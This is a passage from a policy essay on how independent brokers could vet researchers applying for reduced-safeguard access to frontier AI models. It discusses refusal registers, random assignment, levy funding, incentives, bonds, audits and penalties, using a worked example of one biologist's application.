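In one design, every broker would enter its applications in a shared register, giving the applicant's name and laboratory, a short description of the project, the level of access, the decision and the reason. A refused applicant could then no longer pass as a new one, and the next broker could ask what has changed since the refusal. That broker might still admit the applicant to earn a fee, but the overseer could easily find such cases.

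No register of refusals appears to exist for AI models, and there is little evidence from other fields. New York's agreement with the rating agencies, which would have revealed when an issuer left a rating unused, was never properly tested. Public logs of website certificates work, but they record approvals rather than refusals. Hurel and colleagues propose that AI companies share information about security incidents, and cite the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism as an example of such coordination between competitors. Sharing refusals is more sensitive because each entry names a person who may have done nothing wrong.

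The register could lead other brokers to repeat one broker's mistaken refusal. Suppose 950 suitable researchers apply and the first broker wrongly refuses 95 of them. If a second broker judged those 95 afresh and admitted 90%, about ten would remain shut out. If the earlier refusals made it so cautious that it admitted only 45%, about 52 would remain shut out. The damage would be worse if the first broker had refused a scientist to please a developer she had criticised, since the register could turn that refusal into an industry-wide ban.

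Separating facts from opinions would reduce this risk. Every broker should know about a forged letter from an employer. An entry that calls a plan unconvincing is an opinion, so a second reviewer should record a provisional decision before reading it. The applicant should be able to see her entry, correct it and appeal to a panel that neither brokers nor developers appoint. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar arbitration authority to make binding decisions in disputes over what information a company must show its assessor.

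Applications also contain unpublished ideas that a rival laboratory would like to see. The register should therefore hold a summary of the project, show an entry only to a broker who has a current application from the same person or team, and delete opinions after perhaps two years. A refused researcher could evade the register by asking a colleague to file the project under the colleague's name. Searching by laboratory and topic would catch some of these cases but would also flag honest colleagues who work on similar questions.

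### Assignment of applicants to brokers

If researchers cannot choose their broker, a broker cannot attract them by being lenient. Few certification schemes work this way. Raji and colleagues compared ten third-party audit schemes. Private auditors did the work in six, and in all six the audited party chose and paid them. The Gujarat trial is a rare test of assigning auditors instead.

Assigning applicants to brokers stops shopping only if one broker's refusal binds the others. Suppose Ash, the strictest of the biologist's three brokers, admits 2% of unfit applicants, Birch admits 5% and Cedar admits 20%, and their mistakes are independent.

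| Arrangement | Chance that an unfit applicant gets in |
|---|---|
| He chooses Cedar and tries once | 20% |
| He chooses, and tries all three if necessary | 26% |
| A random draw assigns him, but he may reapply until all three have refused | 26% |
| A random draw assigns him, and a refusal binds all three | 9% |

Random assignment fails here if he can keep reapplying, because he will eventually be assigned to Cedar. Making refusals binding would prevent this, but it would shut out many fit applicants unless they could appeal. If the brokers refused 95 fit people and 45 unfit ones, and all of them appealed to a panel that admitted 90% of the fit and 5% of the unfit, the panel would admit about 86 fit people and two unfit ones. A researcher who improved her plan could also reapply, but only to the same broker.

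Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee assign AI assessors, with fixed terms and rules against conflicts of interest. Assessors would bid by submitting an evaluation plan, and the committee would compare prices only among bids that met its technical and security requirements. A developer could object to an assessor with a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but could not choose the replacement. Bidding would be too slow for thousands of short access applications, so it would be better to assign those applications at random among qualified brokers.

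Assigning applications to brokers at random can send an unusual project to a broker who does not understand it. Limiting the draw to brokers with the right expertise helps, but if only one broker knows biology, every biologist can predict where her application will go. Applicants might also describe a biology project as cybersecurity research to reach a different pool of brokers, or invent objections to each strict broker they draw until they get a lenient one.

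### Payment from a pooled levy

A broker has no immediate financial reason to approve a request for access if it earns the same fee for refusing. Kalkar and colleagues describe how such a payment system could work for AI assessors. The law would require frontier developers to pay into a fund in advance, with fees based on their size and the complexity of the work. A fund administrator, governed separately from the body that licenses assessors, would collect the money, assign the work and pay for it. Another public body would approve the administrator's budget, and independent accountants would audit it every year.

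Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the developers nor the original assessor could veto its use. Kalkar and colleagues compare the levy to the fees American drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the government's review of their clinical trials.

The fund for access brokers could be modest. If brokers reviewed 5,000 applications a year at $2,000 each, and appeals and repeat checks added a fifth to the cost, the fund would need $12 million a year. A 0.02% levy on developers' revenue would raise that amount if their combined revenue were $60 billion.

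A voluntary fund would give brokers less security. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, through an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board relies on Meta for further funding.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* why weaker rules on payment may not be enough. They agree with AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, that an auditor's pay should not depend on its findings. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on a developer. But an auditor that follows both rules may still hope that a favourable report will bring more work.

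Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15% of the auditor's fees. A broker paid equally by five developers would get 20% from each, which is over either limit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too few frontier developers for the usual limits to work. They list insurers, funds run by regulators and industry levies as other possible sources of funding. They recommend none of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work, and call for urgent research.

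Individual reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit and require waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Where experts are scarce, recent employees of a developer could still do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. Access brokers would also need a rule about scientific rivals, because a biologist's rival may be the person best qualified to judge her plan.

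A levy would not end catering unless applicants were also assigned to brokers. Even then, a broker could save money by skimming each applicant's file. Developers might also lobby to keep the levy too small to pay for careful reviews.

### Rewards for careful brokers

Paying brokers a bounty for every impostor they catch could fail to prevent skimming. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) show why in *Both Eyes Open*. They model private assessors of AI companies and compare two kinds of government reward. Under a bounty, an assessor earns the reward only by catching a reckless company. Under a "vigilant incentive", every assessor gets the reward but loses it if the government finds that the assessor missed recklessness it should have caught.

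In the main example, careful work costs an assessor 1 unit more than careless work, and the reward is 1.2 units. Companies can see how careful their assessor is, and some behave safely only when it is careful, so a careful assessor finds nothing to catch at these companies. Under the bounty, it ends up 1 unit worse off than a careless assessor, and assessors gradually stop being careful. Under the vigilant incentive, it keeps the reward and ends up 0.2 units ahead of the careless assessor, which loses its reward because it misses the reckless companies.

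When companies respond in this way, careful work pays if

g > c / (1 − p²),

where g is the reward, c is the extra cost of careful work, and p is a careless assessor's chance of catching a reckless company. The chance is squared because the assessor has to catch both of two competing companies to keep its reward. If careless assessors catch nothing, any reward above 1 is enough. If they catch half of the reckless companies, it has to exceed 1.33.

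The vigilant incentive can fail if companies are reckless whatever the assessor does. A careful assessor in the example catches each company 60% of the time, so it catches both 36% of the time. Its expected reward then falls from 1.2 to 0.43, too little to cover the cost of being careful. A larger reward would solve this, but the model predicts that it would also lead to excessive regulation where the risk is low. The model matches companies with assessors, so it does not test what happens when companies can shop for one.

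Bounties would create the same problem for access brokers. Impostors would avoid a broker known for careful checks, so the broker would earn nothing for deterring them. It would be better to pay the broker for every review and take the fee back if it had skipped a step. Kalkar and colleagues likewise oppose paying assessors more for finding more failures. But Bova and colleagues stress that vigilant incentives depend on a government that can discover what the assessors missed.

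### Repeat checks, bonds and liability

The overseer would redo a sample of each broker's decisions to find skipped steps. Kalkar and colleagues propose reviewing some of an AI assessor's work at random, along with high-consequence evaluations and cases that drew credible complaints. If a broker admitted 500 people a year without checking the employers of 25, a random sample of 50 files would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of those 25. If the broker skipped only five checks, the chance would be 41%.

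The sample should include refusals, or a broker could turn away a developer's critics without much risk. Visits should also come without warning. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. Complaints can help direct the checks, since complaints about American nursing homes predicted their results at later inspections. But some groups complain less than others, and a doctoral student may not want to accuse a broker she will need again, so part of the sample should always be random.

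With a forfeitable bond, each broker would risk losing more than one fee. It would deposit money with the overseer and lose some of it for every skipped step that a check revealed. Suppose skipping a step gains the broker $2,000, and the overseer rechecks a tenth of files and finds 90% of the skipped steps in them. The chance of discovery is then 9%, so any penalty above about $22,000 makes skipping unprofitable.

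It would be much harder to prove that a broker had been too generous about a weak plan, so the penalty would have to be far larger. Fear of losing that much could make brokers refuse anything unusual. Bonds therefore suit factual checks better than debatable judgements. Large deposits would also keep small brokers out of the market.

A broker can be sued for harm that a sample misses, but a broker with $5 million in assets cannot pay for an attack that does $1 billion of damage. Compulsory insurance would cover more of the loss and give an insurer a reason to inspect the broker. Liability seems to have made rating agencies too cautious. To avoid the same effect on brokers, the law could protect those that followed the common standard from liability. Brundage and colleagues propose similar protection for AI auditors that follow established best practice.

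### Removal of a broker's authority

An overseer whose only penalty is closing a broker will usually do nothing. Kalkar and colleagues propose a range of penalties for AI assessors. An assessor with minor problems would get a deadline to correct them, and one whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, an assessor would receive no new assignments while the overseer reviewed its licence.

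Stopping new assignments would let researchers the broker had already admitted finish their projects. Browser makers have done something similar by rejecting a certificate authority's new certificates while accepting its old ones. If the broker had been careless about checking identities, however, the overseer would have to recheck everyone the broker had admitted.

Removal is a credible threat only if other brokers can take over the work. If five brokers had equal shares and one closed, each of the others would need to handle 25% more applications. If the closed broker had 60% of the market, the others would need to handle two and a half times as many. A cap on market share would prevent any broker from becoming too large to remove. The owners of a closed broker might also start another under a new name, so the overseer should be able to ban individuals, as American regulators can with financial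 auditors.

A developer should be able to suspend a researcher's credentials immediately if it suspects an attack. It should not be able to remove a broker on its own, because it could use that power to punish a broker that admitted too many critics. It should have to complain to the overseer and give evidence, and the broker should have a right to reply.

### One application under a combined design

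The biologist wants six months of access to a model with reduced safeguards. She files a single application with a central office, explaining what she will ask the model, why the public version is not enough, and where she will keep the answers. The office searches the register for her name, laboratory and project. If another broker had refused her, the office would detect the shopping through this search.

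A random draw among qualified brokers assigns her application to Cedar. She might have chosen Cedar for its leniency, but leniency no longer brings it extra applicants. Cedar confirms her identity with her employer, then refuses her because her plan is vague and her answers would sit on a shared drive. The fund pays Cedar the same fee for refusing her as for approving her, which removes the usual reward for catering to her.

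She rewrites the plan, arranges encrypted storage and applies again. The register links the two applications, so the new one goes back to Cedar and she cannot take it to Birch instead. Cedar approves it.

The developer then has a few days to object in writing. It says the applicant is unsuitable, citing only a paper she published about flaws in its safeguards. The rules do not allow refusal on that ground, so the appeal panel overrules the objection. If Cedar had refused her for the same reason, she could have appealed. A repeat check of refusals might also have exposed the improper reason, though both the appeal and the check could miss a plausible pretext. The panel's decision helps her only if the law or a contract requires the developer to provide access.

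A specialist checks the security of the applicant's computers and storage before she gets a login, as Hurel and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators. The developer issues credentials that work only for the approved tasks and expire after 180 days. Her approval covers one version of the model, so she needs a short new review if the developer replaces it with a more capable one. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that an audit's conclusions should lapse when the facts behind them change.

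In the third month, the overseer randomly selects her file for review. A reviewer calls her employer, using the number on its website because a forger could have supplied the one on the application, and asks to inspect her storage. If Cedar had approved her without the required checks, the overseer would find out at this point, and Cedar would lose its fee and part of its bond.

On day 180, her credentials expire automatically. Cedar uses a closing checklist to confirm that she has destroyed the data she agreed to destroy and that no dormant accounts remain. If she wants another six months, a different reviewer decides. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which monitors were more lenient towards suppliers they had inspected before. A new reviewer would need time to understand the project, though, and studies of rotation among financial auditors have had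 mixed results, partly because new auditors know less about the client.

None of these checks would stop a well-qualified scientist who had a sound plan but secretly intended to cause harm. Detecting him would depend mostly on the developer monitoring what he asked the model.

### What brokers could still do differently

Having several brokers lets the overseer compare them, even if they all apply the same rules to applicants they did not choose. Random assignment gives each broker a similar mix of applicants, so if Cedar approves 80% of 400 applications while Ash and Birch each approve 60% of theirs, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Cedar may be too lenient, or the other two too strict, and repeat checks can show which. If researchers chose their own brokers, Cedar could claim that it attracted better applicants.

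Brokers could also compete safely on some parts of the service. One might answer in three days and another in ten, as long as both completed the required checks. They could differ in how much they helped with research plans, secure storage or university paperwork. They could also favor different kinds of research, with one encouraging speculative projects and another encouraging replications of earlier experiments.

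Such competition requires researchers to have some choice, which is compatible with assignment if advice and approval are separate. The biologist could choose Birch to help her design the project, while the draw sent her application to Ash or Cedar. Birch would not be allowed to review it, because advisers have reasons to please their customers. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that financial auditors do worse work for clients who are likely to buy other services from them, and that pay consultants recommend higher salaries for chief executives whose companies buy more from the consultants' firms.

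All brokers should apply the same identity checks and the same security requirements for a given level of access, and should ask researchers for the same evidence to justify it. The permitted grounds for refusal, the limits on publication, the expiry rules and the duty to use the register also have to be the same. If any of these varied, a researcher or developer would again have a reason to prefer one broker's decision to another's.

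Uniform checks would still leave every broker with the same blind spots. To look for them, each broker could try an extra check of its own on a small random share of applications. If one of these extra checks caught impostors that the standard checks had missed, the overseer could require every broker to use it.
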